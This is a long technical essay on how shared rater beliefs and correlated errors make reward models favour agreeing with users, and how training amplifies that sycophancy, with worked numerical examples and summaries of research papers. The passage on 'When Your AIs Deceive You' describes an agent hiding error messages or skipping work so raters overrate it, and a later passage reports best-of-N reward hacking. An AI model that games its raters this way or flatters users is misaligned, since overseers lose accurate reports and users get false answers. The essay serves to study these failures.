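*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a majority is right. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. Suppose 65 of 100 raters wrongly say that shaving thickens hair. A developer who treats them as independent voters with 61.2% accuracy would put the chance that the majority is wrong at about one in a million.

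A developer who knew about the shared belief would draw nearly the opposite conclusion. These raters would choose the claim about 72% of the time if it were true and 65% of the time if it were false, so 65 votes out of 100 is evidence against it. Starting from the same 70% prior, the developer should assign the claim a probability of only about 40%.

### A shifted average and a smaller sample

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate two effects that are easy to confuse. Suppose a fraction f of labels come from raters whose probability of preferring one answer has moved by δ. The pooled rate then moves by f × δ, even if all the raters judge independently. In the shaving example, neutral raters prefer the false answer 45.5% of the time and the 70% belief adds 19.1 points, so the false answer wins a majority when f exceeds 4.5/19.1, or just under a quarter.

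Correlation between raters doesn't change this shift. It reduces the effective size of the sample, meaning the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise estimate. With n raters and an average correlation of γ between them, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, perhaps working for the same contractors, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each group is worth about 9.6 independent raters, and all 1,000 together are worth about 48.

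Raters' errors can also be correlated without any shift towards a belief. Suppose a thousand neutral raters all look up a false claim on the same web page, which is right 65% of the time, and then choose with the usual noise. Over many such claims, 45.5% of their labels favour the false answer, the same share as if they had checked separately. But on each claim the majority follows the page, so it is wrong 35% of the time, whereas with separate checks it would almost never be wrong. The correlation between their labels is about 0.08, which makes the thousand raters about as informative as 12 independent ones.

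A developer could reduce this problem by sending raters to different sources, but that wouldn't remove a belief they already held. Errors from web pages also vary with the page, so they may point in different directions on different topics, whereas a shared belief produces errors in the same direction every time the topic comes up.

A shared belief can show up as a shifted average or as correlated errors, depending on whether we look at one claim or many. On the shaving claim alone, the raters' labels are independent and their average is shifted. Over all 1,000 claims, the belief is right for some and wrong for others, so the raters' errors are correlated, at about 0.12. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Serguei Kaniovski that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies.

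The best recent measurements of correlated errors come from AI judges, which developers increasingly use as raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

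More sophisticated, established methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers to learn from. In a test where the judges picked the better of two answers, as raters do, the effective number was 2.0.

Kohli counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the majority vote of 100 human annotators. If the annotators shared a mistake, a model that avoided it would have counted as wrong. The study therefore measures how often the models depart from human opinion together, which is a little different from how often they are wrong together.

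There is much less evidence for human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation within groups of raters in preference training, and their own figures are illustrative. Their main hypothesis is that stressful working conditions, such as repeated exposure to distressing material, may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They outline an audit to test this but report no data from raters. Their planned pilot would compare three versions of one public model, Tulu 3 8B, to see whether their measures of emotional style work. They say it could not show that the raters' state caused any difference.

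Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts human preferences that it wasn't trained on. If those preferences come from the same raters, a model that has learned their shared error will pass.

### Why votes can't reveal a shared mistake

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) explains why a majority can be wrong even when every voter reasons perfectly. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania will say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city in that state. A minority say no, probably because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Almost everyone has the majority's evidence, even though it is weaker than the minority's.

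Suppose three consistent raters in the shaving example each hold the 70% belief, and each makes an independent check that comes out against the claim. Each is still 55.7% sure of it, so all three vote that shaving thickens hair. The vote counts their shared prior three times, once through each rater. Someone who pooled their evidence would count the prior once and the checks three times, which gives odds of 7/3 × (0.35/0.65)³, or about 0.36, and a probability of only 27% for the claim.

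Prelec and colleagues found the same thing when they asked experts on 20th-century art, mostly gallery managers, to price artworks. People who know that expensive works are rare will sensibly guess low when they are unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

Weighting votes by confidence may seem the obvious remedy, but Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can guarantee the right answer. Their proof uses two questions with different correct answers. In both, two thirds of people vote yes and are 67% sure, and one third vote no and are 83% sure:

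| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior for "yes" | 58% | 33% |
| "Yes" votes if "yes" is correct | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if "no" is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| "Yes" votes in fact | 67% | 67% |

Every voter in both cases has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and someone who saw only the votes and the confidence levels couldn't tell the two questions apart. Preference labels have the same limitation. If 64.6% of noisy raters choose an answer, it may be false and the raters may have started out 70% confident in it, or it may be true and the raters may have started out neutral and relied on a check that is right 77% of the time.

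The missing information is how many votes each answer would get if it were true and if it were false. Voters can supply some of it by predicting how other people will vote. Prelec and colleagues choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer. In the Philadelphia case, ideal voters would predict about 81% for yes on average, but only 67% vote yes, so the rule chooses no. In the Columbia case, they would predict about 42% for yes, which is less than the actual share, so the rule chooses yes.

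The rule would also work for the shaving claim. Raters who knew how others tend to judge would predict that about 30.4% of labels would favour the correction, and the actual share would be 35.4%, so the correction is surprisingly popular. But with 100 labels, chance alone typically moves the share by about five points, so the developer would need several hundred labels for one comparison.

The surprisingly popular rule can't help if raters are perfectly consistent, because all of them will pick the belief-consistent answer and predict that everyone else will too. A developer could avoid this by telling raters to choose the claim only if they are more than 70% sure of it. Raters whose check came out against the claim would then choose the correction, and a simple majority would pick the correct answer. The proof that the surprisingly popular answer is correct covers thresholds like this one,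 but to choose a useful threshold, the developer has to know roughly how strong the raters' belief is.

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items, covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals, although each of those questions named the state's largest city, which invites the mistake that the rule corrects. On general knowledge it was 14%. The general knowledge study was the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers, and their average predictions fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Predictions near an even split give the rule little information, and paid raters in a hurry may make similar predictions.

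The rule also can't supply evidence that nobody has. If every rater grew up with the same story about shaving and no check could show whether it was true, their votes and predictions would be the same either way.

### Modelling the raters' beliefs

A developer who has only labels can try to infer the raters' beliefs from them. *Accounting for Confirmation Bias in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2021) presents a method for this. Gemalmaz and Yin asked workers to label statements about gun control as factual or opinion, regardless of whether they agreed with them. Earlier research had found that Americans more often call a statement factual when it appeals to their political side.

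In their model, the probability that a worker calls a statement factual is

exp(−k[(1 − w)g² + wz])

Here g is the political distance between the worker and the statement, from 0 to 1, and z is 0 if the statement is factual and 1 if it is opinion. The weight w is 1 for a worker who ignores politics and 0 for one who judges only by politics, and k is a general reluctance to say "factual". These letters differ from the paper's. With k = 2 and w = 0.5, a worker who shares a statement's politics always says "factual" if the statement is factual, and says it 37% of the time if the statement is opinion. A worker at the opposite political extreme says "factual" 37% of the time for a factual statement and 14% of the time for an opinion.

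The method uses an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. The algorithm estimates each statement's correct label from its current guesses about the workers, revises its guesses about the workers and the statements' politics to fit those labels better, and repeats. It doesn't need to be given any correct labels or the workers' politics.

Gemalmaz and Yin collected 1,320 responses from 110 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom judged the same 12 statements. Over all 12 statements, workers' politics correlated only weakly with the direction of their mistakes (−0.086, not statistically significant). The correlation was stronger, at −0.255, for the three statements that workers most often got wrong. This fits the noisy Bayesian model, in which people rely more on prior belief when they are less able to check a statement, but Gemalmaz and Yin picked those three statements using the same labels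 that they used to measure the correlation.

They compared their method with a majority vote and six other algorithms. Theirs was almost always more accurate, and its lead grew with the number of workers. They show the size of the gain only in a chart. The test had 12 statements, so getting one more right raises accuracy by over eight percentage points. The result is encouraging, but the test is too small to show how much developers would gain on other tasks.

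Their simulations are more informative about when the method should help, although they favour it because the simulated workers followed the model's own equation. The method's lead was largest when workers were strongly biased and their politics varied widely or were polarised. When most workers had similar values, it did no better than the best existing algorithms.

The equation suggests why. If 37% of workers call a statement factual, it could be a fact they all oppose or an opinion they all share, and only workers with different politics can help tell which. In the shaving example, the method would have the most information when half the raters have a prior of 70% and half have a prior of 30%, but in that case the pooled labels already lean towards the truth. It would have the least when all the raters have a prior of 70%, where 64.6% of the labels are wrong.

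## How a reward model learns the raters' preference for agreement

When 64.6% of labels favour the answer that shaving thickens hair, the reward model has to turn that percentage into scores. The Bradley–Terry rule links the two:

P(raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are predicted to choose each one half the time. If one answer scores 1 point higher, raters are predicted to choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them.

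### From a label rate to a score

Developers fit the scores by penalising the reward model for giving a low probability to the labels that raters actually gave. If a share p of the labels favours the first answer and the model predicts q, the average penalty is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

At p = 0.646, the penalty is 0.693 for a prediction of 50%, 0.650 for 64.6% and 0.714 for 80%. For any p, the penalty is smallest when the prediction q equals p, so the best-fitting difference in scores is the log-odds of the label rate, ln(p / (1 − p)).

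If every rater holds the 70% belief, the false answer gets a reward advantage of ln(0.646/0.354) = 0.60. If half hold it at 70% and half at 30%, raters prefer the false answer 46.2% of the time and its advantage is −0.15, which slightly favours the correction.

The false answer's advantage grows as raters become more consistent. The steadier rater from section 2, who chose according to the square of the posterior odds, picked the false answer 73% of the time, which gives that answer an advantage of 1.00. Perfectly consistent raters would pick it every time, and then no finite advantage would fit best, because a larger one would always lower the penalty. The size of the advantage would then depend on something outside the labels, such as a limit on large scores or an early end to training.

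A reward model also has to score answers to questions that no rater has seen, so it can't learn a separate rate for each claim. Suppose users state views that raters believe with 70% probability, and the model can't tell which of the 1,000 claims in section 2 are false. Noisy raters choose the agreeing answer for about 506 of the 700 true claims and 194 of the 300 false ones, or 70% overall. The model then gives agreement a log-odds advantage of 0.85 on every claim, which equals the log-odds of the raters' prior. For the false claims, the labels imply an advantage of only 0.60. The raters' checks favour the truth on each claim, but this effect disappears when the model averages over claims that it can't tell apart.

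Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much the answers in three public preference datasets validated the user. When the user's factual claim was correct, the preferred answer in two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, was more validating than the rejected one about 14 percentage points more often than it was less validating. The researchers point out that there is a good reason to reward agreement in these cases, but that a model may still learn from them that agreement in general earns reward.

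### The tilt in mixed pairs

A prompt usually has many possible answers, so Shapira and colleagues need a measure of bias that covers all of them. When the user from section 1 wrote that their beard had thickened since they started shaving, some of the base policy's answers accept this and others correct it. A *mixed pair* contains one answer of each kind. Each mixed pair has a probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, which can be converted to log-odds. The *mixed-pair bias statistic*, B, is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs, with each answer weighted by how often the base policy produces it.

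With only one answer of each kind, B is 0.60 when all the raters share the user's mistake and −0.15 when they are split. The *reward gap* is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Theorem 4 of the paper states that the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive, provided some set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences on every pair.

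The proof splits the fitting penalty into two parts. One comes from randomness in the labels, which no choice of scores can reduce. The other measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. By assumption some scores achieve a match, so the best-fitting scores must do so too. The difference in score between the two answers in each mixed pair then equals the log-odds of the raters' preference. Averaged over mixed pairs, the score difference is the reward gap and the log-odds is B, so the two are equal, which is a stronger result than having the same sign.

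The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own score. With 100 labels on a single pair, the estimated advantage is typically off by about 0.2 by chance. That error is small compared with an advantage of 0.60, but it could easily flip the sign of an advantage of −0.15.

### Winning most comparisons with a lower average score

Because B averages log-odds, agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward. Suppose four fifths of the agreeing answers simply tell the user that shaving thickened their beard, and raters prefer these to a correction 64.6% of the time. The other fifth also advise shaving several times a day over broken skin, and raters prefer these only 5% of the time. Agreement wins

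0.8 × 0.646 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 52.7%

of the mixed pairs. The reward gap is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × (−2.94) = −0.11

The rare bad answers lose so often that they pull the average score of agreeing answers below that of corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however often agreement wins, because log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches zero. But with two kinds of agreeing answer, as in their proof, the extreme cases are unrealistic. For agreement to win 95% of mixed pairs and still have a lower average score, the bad answers would have to win only about one comparison in 10^47, which no set of labels could establish. The possibility matters when agreement wins by a modest margin, as it does here.

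A developer therefore can't use the share of comparisons that agreement wins to predict whether a reward will favour agreement. Although the average is negative, the ordinary agreeing answers still score 0.60 above the corrections, which will matter once training starts to favour the highest-scoring answers.

### When no set of scores fits

Under Bradley–Terry scores, the log-odds of preferences add. If the log-odds of preferring A to B are 1 and those of preferring B to C are 0.5, the log-odds of preferring A to C must be 1.5. Labels pooled across raters can violate this rule even when each rater follows it.

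Suppose half of the raters care only about writing and half only about whether an answer accepts the user's view. Answer A is well written and agrees with the user, B is clumsy and agrees, and C is clumsy and corrects the user. The first group favours A over B with log-odds of 2 and is indifferent between B and C. The second group is indifferent between A and B and favours B over C with log-odds of 2. Both groups favour A over C with log-odds of 2. In the pooled labels, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. Each of these is a log-odds of 0.80, and they add up to 1.60, but the pooled log-odds of A over C are 2, so no single set of scores fits all three pairs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the same kind of mixture for raters whose judgments shift with their working conditions.

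Shapira and colleagues show that a poor fit can reverse the sign of the reward gap. In their example, the base policy gives two agreeing answers, A1 and A2, 10% and 50% of the time, and two corrections, C1 and C2, 30% and 10% of the time. Raters mostly prefer A2 to C2, C2 to C1 and C1 to A2, so their preferences run in a circle. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores gives these results on the mixed pairs:

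| Pair | Share of mixed pairs | Agreeing answer wins | Log-odds | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and C1 | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 40% |
| A1 and C2 | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50% |
| A2 and C1 | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47% |
| A2 and C2 | 20.8% | 98.0% | +3.89 | 58% |
| Average | | 48.4% | +0.32 | 48% |

B is 0.32, almost entirely because A2 nearly always beats C2. The fitted model can't match both that result and the others in the circle, so it predicts a much narrower win, and the reward gap is −0.066. The averages in the last row agree because the best Bradley–Terry fit always reproduces the overall share of mixed pairs that agreement wins, even when it gets individual pairs wrong. Here that share is just under half, and the fitted scores also come out against agreement.

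The preferences in this example are chosen to produce a reversal, so it can't show how often one happens. Theorem 5 limits the possible damage. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' true probability and the fitted one, and suppose that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

The proof uses the slope of the log-odds curve, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The curve is steepest at the ends of the range, so an error of one percentage point in a probability changes the log-odds by at most 0.01/(δ(1 − δ)). Averaging this bound over the mixed pairs gives the error term.

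If B is 0.60 and all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, the theorem guarantees that the reward favours agreement as long as the model's predictions are wrong by less than 9.6 points on average. If the probabilities range from 5% to 95%, the margin shrinks to 2.9 points. For the split raters, whose lean is −0.15, the reward is guaranteed to keep the direction of the lean only if the average error is below 2.4 points, even with probabilities between 20% and 80%. In the circular example, the probabilities run as high as 98% and the average error is about 17 points, so the theorem guarantees only that the gap is above about −8.5, which doesn't show that the reward favours agreement.

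### Why raters might prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest that B might be positive because raters may want to support the user or may share the user's mistake (self-agreement). Section 1 covers both reasons.

For support, they cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Self-agreement could also contribute to that result, because a rater who shares the user's false belief will favour the matching answer even after controlling for truthfulness.

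When raters are unsure, a little support can change which answer they prefer. If it adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the agreeing answer, it outweighs the split raters' lean towards the correction. But a rater who gives the shaving claim only a 5% chance of being true starts with log-odds of −2.94, which only a very strong wish to please would overcome. Support should therefore do most of its harm on claims that raters can't judge, where their own beliefs also have the most influence.

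### The author-coupling conjecture

Under author-coupled labelling (section 1), raters judge answers to prompts they wrote, so they share any mistakes in those prompts. If self-agreement is an important cause of the tilt, the tilt should be strongest here, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture.

The running example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of the population gives the shaving claim 70% and half gives it 30%, and each person states the view they lean towards when they write a prompt. All of them label as noisy Bayesian raters with no wish to please anyone. The table gives the reward advantage of agreeing with the user:

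| Who labels the answers | User says shaving thickens hair | User says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the prompt | +0.60 | +0.96 |
| A random member of the split population | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| A random member of a population that all holds the 70% belief | +0.60 | −0.60 |

When people rate the answers to their own prompts, agreeing with them earns a reward whichever side of the question they take. A reward model that sees equal numbers of prompts from each side can learn a general rule that agreeing with the user is worth about 0.77, even though no rater intended to flatter anyone. With separate raters, the advantages on the two sides cancel. But if everyone shares a mistake, separate raters reward agreement with a user who states it as much as the prompt writers would, as the last row shows.

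Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture, and there seems to be no published experiment that does. The nearest evidence comes from the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of an open platform, HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment used annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one more often than it was less agreeable, by these margins:

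| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margin is much larger in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where people judged as the user or as if they were the user, than in Community Alignment. Ties don't explain the difference. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry advantages of about 0.35 and 0.10.

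The pattern is what the conjecture predicts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built Community Alignment by prompting a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Raters choosing between a religious and a secular reply to a bereaved user may care little about which is more agreeable. The Community Alignment raters also came from samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention the annotators' roles as one possible explanation, and they audited the labels without training a model on them. Their figures also mix cases where agreement was right with cases where it was wrong, so the figures don't measure B.

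Product feedback is author-coupled because people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot are judging replies to their own messages. OpenAI explains in *expanding on sycophancy* that its April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on these clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the episode can't show how much the clicks contributed. It also can't show whether users rewarded replies for matching their beliefs or simply enjoyed being agreed with.

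A developer could test this directly by giving the same pairs of answers to each prompt's author and to separate raters. If the figures in the running example were right, about 110 labels from each group would usually be enough to distinguish 64.6% from 46.2%. But a difference alone wouldn't show that raters favor answers matching their own beliefs, because people may also enjoy being agreed with more than seeing a stranger agreed with. To separate the two explanations, the developer would need a third group of raters who share the author's belief but didn't write the prompt. If they label as the authors do, shared belief is enough to explain the difference.

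### Raters who see only part of what happened

A related model needs neither a user's opinion nor a wish to please. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who judge an AI agent's work from an incomplete record. The agent might run commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log. The rater knows what outcomes they want, forms a belief about what happened, and scores each log by the expected value of the outcomes that could lie behind it. With k for how consistently the rater chooses, the probability of preferring log 1 to log 2 is

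1 / (1 + e^−k(expected value given log 1 − expected value given log 2))

This is the Bradley–Terry rule with scores that depend on the rater's beliefs. A developer who assumes the rater saw everything will treat those scores as the value of what really happened, and training will then favour work that looks good to the rater.

Lang and colleagues' first example is an agent that installs graphics software and can hide any error messages. Suppose, with invented values, that installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and leaving the computer alone 0. Showing errors is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding them is worth 0. But a rater who sees a silent log can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install anything. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is only 20% likely, they score the silent log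 at −1.2, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.4 on average. Hiding errors looks better than showing them unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is at least 83%.

In the first failure, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, a policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, while making the rater overestimate its results more. In the second, *overjustification*, a policy does worse than the best one while making the rater underestimate its results less. In the example, a successful installation normally leaves a silent log. A suspicious rater takes this to mean that the agent did nothing, so training favours a long, detailed log that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater is too trusting, the agent can skip the installation, since that also leaves a silent log.

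Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best by the rater's scores but not in reality with one that is best in reality but not by the rater's scores. They prove that when each outcome always produces the same record, the first policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the second. The first policy looks better but is actually worse, so the difference between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That difference is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate is larger or the underestimate is smaller. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains on labels without a separate reward model.

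Like the noisy Bayesian rater, Lang and colleagues' rater wants the right thing and uses a belief to fill in what they can't see. Lang and colleagues compare a policy with the truly best one, while Shapira and colleagues measure whether it agrees with someone. Lang and colleagues' model also shows that a better model of the rater can sometimes achieve little. Even with unlimited labels and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs, a developer may be unable to work out separate values for two outcomes that leave the same record, because comparisons involving that record reveal only their average value under the rater's belief. In the graphics example, the labels can't show whether the rater values a successful installation differently when the agent has suppressed error messages. But in the example where a successful installation normally leaves a silent log, the labels as a whole are enough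 to work out how the rater values each outcome relative to the others.

In the shaving example, a developer may know that noisy raters start out 70% confident in the claim and make a check that is 65% accurate. The developer can then work out that the belief-consistent answer should have an advantage of 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.60 if it is false, and with enough labels can tell which is the case. Perfectly consistent raters would favour the claim in every label either way, so knowing their beliefs wouldn't help the developer tell whether it is true.

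Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four small simulated cases, with a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that allowed for the rater's beliefs found it in three cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when the labels determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. With real raters, the developer would first have to find out what each person believes, and beliefs vary between raters.

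## How optimising against the reward amplifies or reduces agreement

The reward gap affects users only after developers have trained the language model to score well. How much it changes the model's answers depends on the optimisation pressure and on how often the model agreed with users before training. In the running example, a user says that shaving thickens hair, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. An agreeing answer scores 0.60 more than a correction if every rater holds the 70% belief, but 0.15 less if half the raters lean each way.

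### Reweighting the base policy

In the formulation that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training looks for the policy with the largest value of

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It averages the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighting each answer by its new probability. It is zero if the distribution has not changed. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving.

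If β = 1, agreement has a reward of 0.60 and correction has a reward of zero, an untrained model that agrees 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.18. Training it to agree 44% of the time raises the average reward to 0.263, or 0.220 after subtracting a divergence penalty of 0.043. At 60% agreement, the average reward is 0.36 but the penalty is 0.192, which leaves 0.168, less than the untrained model gets. The best policy agrees 44% of the time.

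There is a general formula for the best policy. It multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its score:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. For any policy, the objective equals (1/β) × (ln Z − that policy's KL divergence from the new policy). The divergence is zero for the new policy and positive for every other, so no other policy does as well.

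When all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, Z cancels, and the formula becomes

odds of agreement = base odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Training therefore adds β × gap to the log-odds of agreement, just as evidence adds to the log-odds of a belief. The base odds are 3 to 7, and the results are:

| Optimisation pressure β | Gap of +0.60 (all raters at 70%) | Gap of −0.15 (raters split) |
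|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 27% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% |
| 4 | 83% | 19% |
| 8 | 98% | 11% |

Only the product of β and the reward matters, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as raising β. With the same belief and the same check, the steadier raters from section 2 produced a reward gap of 1.00. Training on their labels at β = 4 would give 96% agreement.

The raters who share the false belief prefer the agreeing answer 64.6% of the time, and the trained model gives it more often than that once β exceeds about 2.4. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied this mismatch for matters of taste, such as whether to suggest coffee or tea. They show that a model trained with a KL penalty can end up with preferences unlike the raters', even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the base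 policy's preferences carry over. In extreme cases, a minority preference almost disappears. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over different answers, which makes the model's choices match the raters' preferences.

That aim is reasonable for preferences about drinks but poor for questions of fact. If the shaving question had only two possible answers, their method would give the false one 64.6% of the time whatever the base policy did, because it removes the base policy's leanings, including its 70% leaning towards the truth. The ordinary penalty at β = 1 would give the false answer 44% of the time.

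### The change as a covariance

Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues covers any measurable behaviour, such as length, politeness or agreement, and any pattern of scores:

change in the average behaviour = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to get larger weights. Here the averages are taken over the base policy's answers, so a developer could in principle predict the effect of training by sampling from the base policy and scoring the samples.

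If the behaviour is either present or absent, the covariance splits into simple parts. Write M₁ for the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers and M₀ for the same average over corrections. Then

change in agreement = P(agree) × P(correct) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

with both probabilities taken from the base policy. At β = 1 and a gap of 0.60, M₁ is 1.822, M₀ is 1 and Z is 1.247. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.822 / 1.247, or about 14 percentage points, which takes 30% to 44%.

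When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is roughly

β × P(agree) × P(correct) × reward gap

When optimisation pressure is weak enough, the sign of the average reward gap therefore determines whether agreement increases or decreases (Theorem 2). This is why the previous section covered when raters' preferences produce a positive gap.

The theorem also covers an average over many prompts, with each prompt's gap weighted by P(agree) × P(correct). Suppose the gap is +0.60 on one prompt, where the base policy agrees 1% of the time, and −0.15 on another, where it agrees 30% of the time. The average gap is positive, but light training reduces average agreement because the first prompt has few agreeing answers to promote. By β = 8, agreement has risen to 55% on the first prompt and fallen to 11% on the second, so average agreement has more than doubled, from 15.5%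 to about 33%.

Shapira and colleagues remark that a base policy that is sure of its own knowledge, whatever the user says, effectively escapes amplification because P(agree) × P(correct) is close to zero. This holds only under moderate optimisation pressure. A model that agrees 1% of the time moves to only 1.8% at β = 1, but to 10% at β = 4 and to half of all answers at about β = 7.6. With a fixed reward gap, agreement grows slowly when it is rare and fastest as it passes 50%. A confident base policy delays this growth, and the delay is longer when agreeing answers are rarer to begin with.

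### Picking the best of N answers

Developers can instead return the highest-scoring of N answers from the base policy. An answer wins if each of the other N − 1 draws scores no higher. Let U be the answer's quantile, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than it does. The chance of beating all the others is U^(N−1), and the winner could come from any of the N draws, so selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). Theorem 3 follows:

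change in the average behaviour = N × covariance(behaviour, U^(N−1))

The formula has the same form as Theorem 1, but it uses the rank of the score instead of its size. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the model returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections, so agreement is 1 − 0.7^N. That is 51% with two draws, 76% with four and 94% with eight. These figures are the same whether the margin is 0.60 or 0.001. If every correction outscores every agreeing answer, agreement is 0.3^N, which is 0.8% with four draws. The split raters' lean of −0.15, which reduced agreement to 19% at β = 4, would then nearly eliminate it.

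KL divergence explains the contrast. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a formula in which the best of N answers diverges from the base policy by ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 whatever the size of the gap. Training at β = 4 diverges by 0.59 when the gap is 0.60 but by only 0.03 when it is −0.15. Training has a penalty on divergence, which best-of-N selection lacks, so a weak preference changes the policy only a little.

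Real scores also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement, such as style and length, so the two groups overlap. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agreeing group's average is 0.60 higher:

| Answers drawn | Agreeing answers always score higher | Scores overlap, average gap 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 43% |
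| 16 | 99.7% | 54% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 65% |

When the two groups' rewards overlap, the size of the gap matters again, relative to the spread from other differences between answers. In training under a KL penalty, however, an equal spread in both groups multiplies M₁ and M₀ by the same factor, which cancels, so agreement at β = 4 is still 83%.

Soft best-of-N is a compromise that draws N answers and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to e^(β × reward). With four draws, β = 4 and no overlap, agreement is 65% for a gap of 0.60, 33% for a trivial gap of 0.05 and 21% for a gap of −0.15. Hard selection gives 76% for both positive gaps and 0.8% for the negative one.

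*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots, with 75 candidates and 60 test cases. Larger N had increasingly favoured candidates with overly optimistic predicted scores. Softer selection helped modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations. For the shaving claim, softer selection reduces the harm when the gap has the wrong sign, but also reduces the benefit when it has the right sign.

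### When the average gap gives the wrong direction

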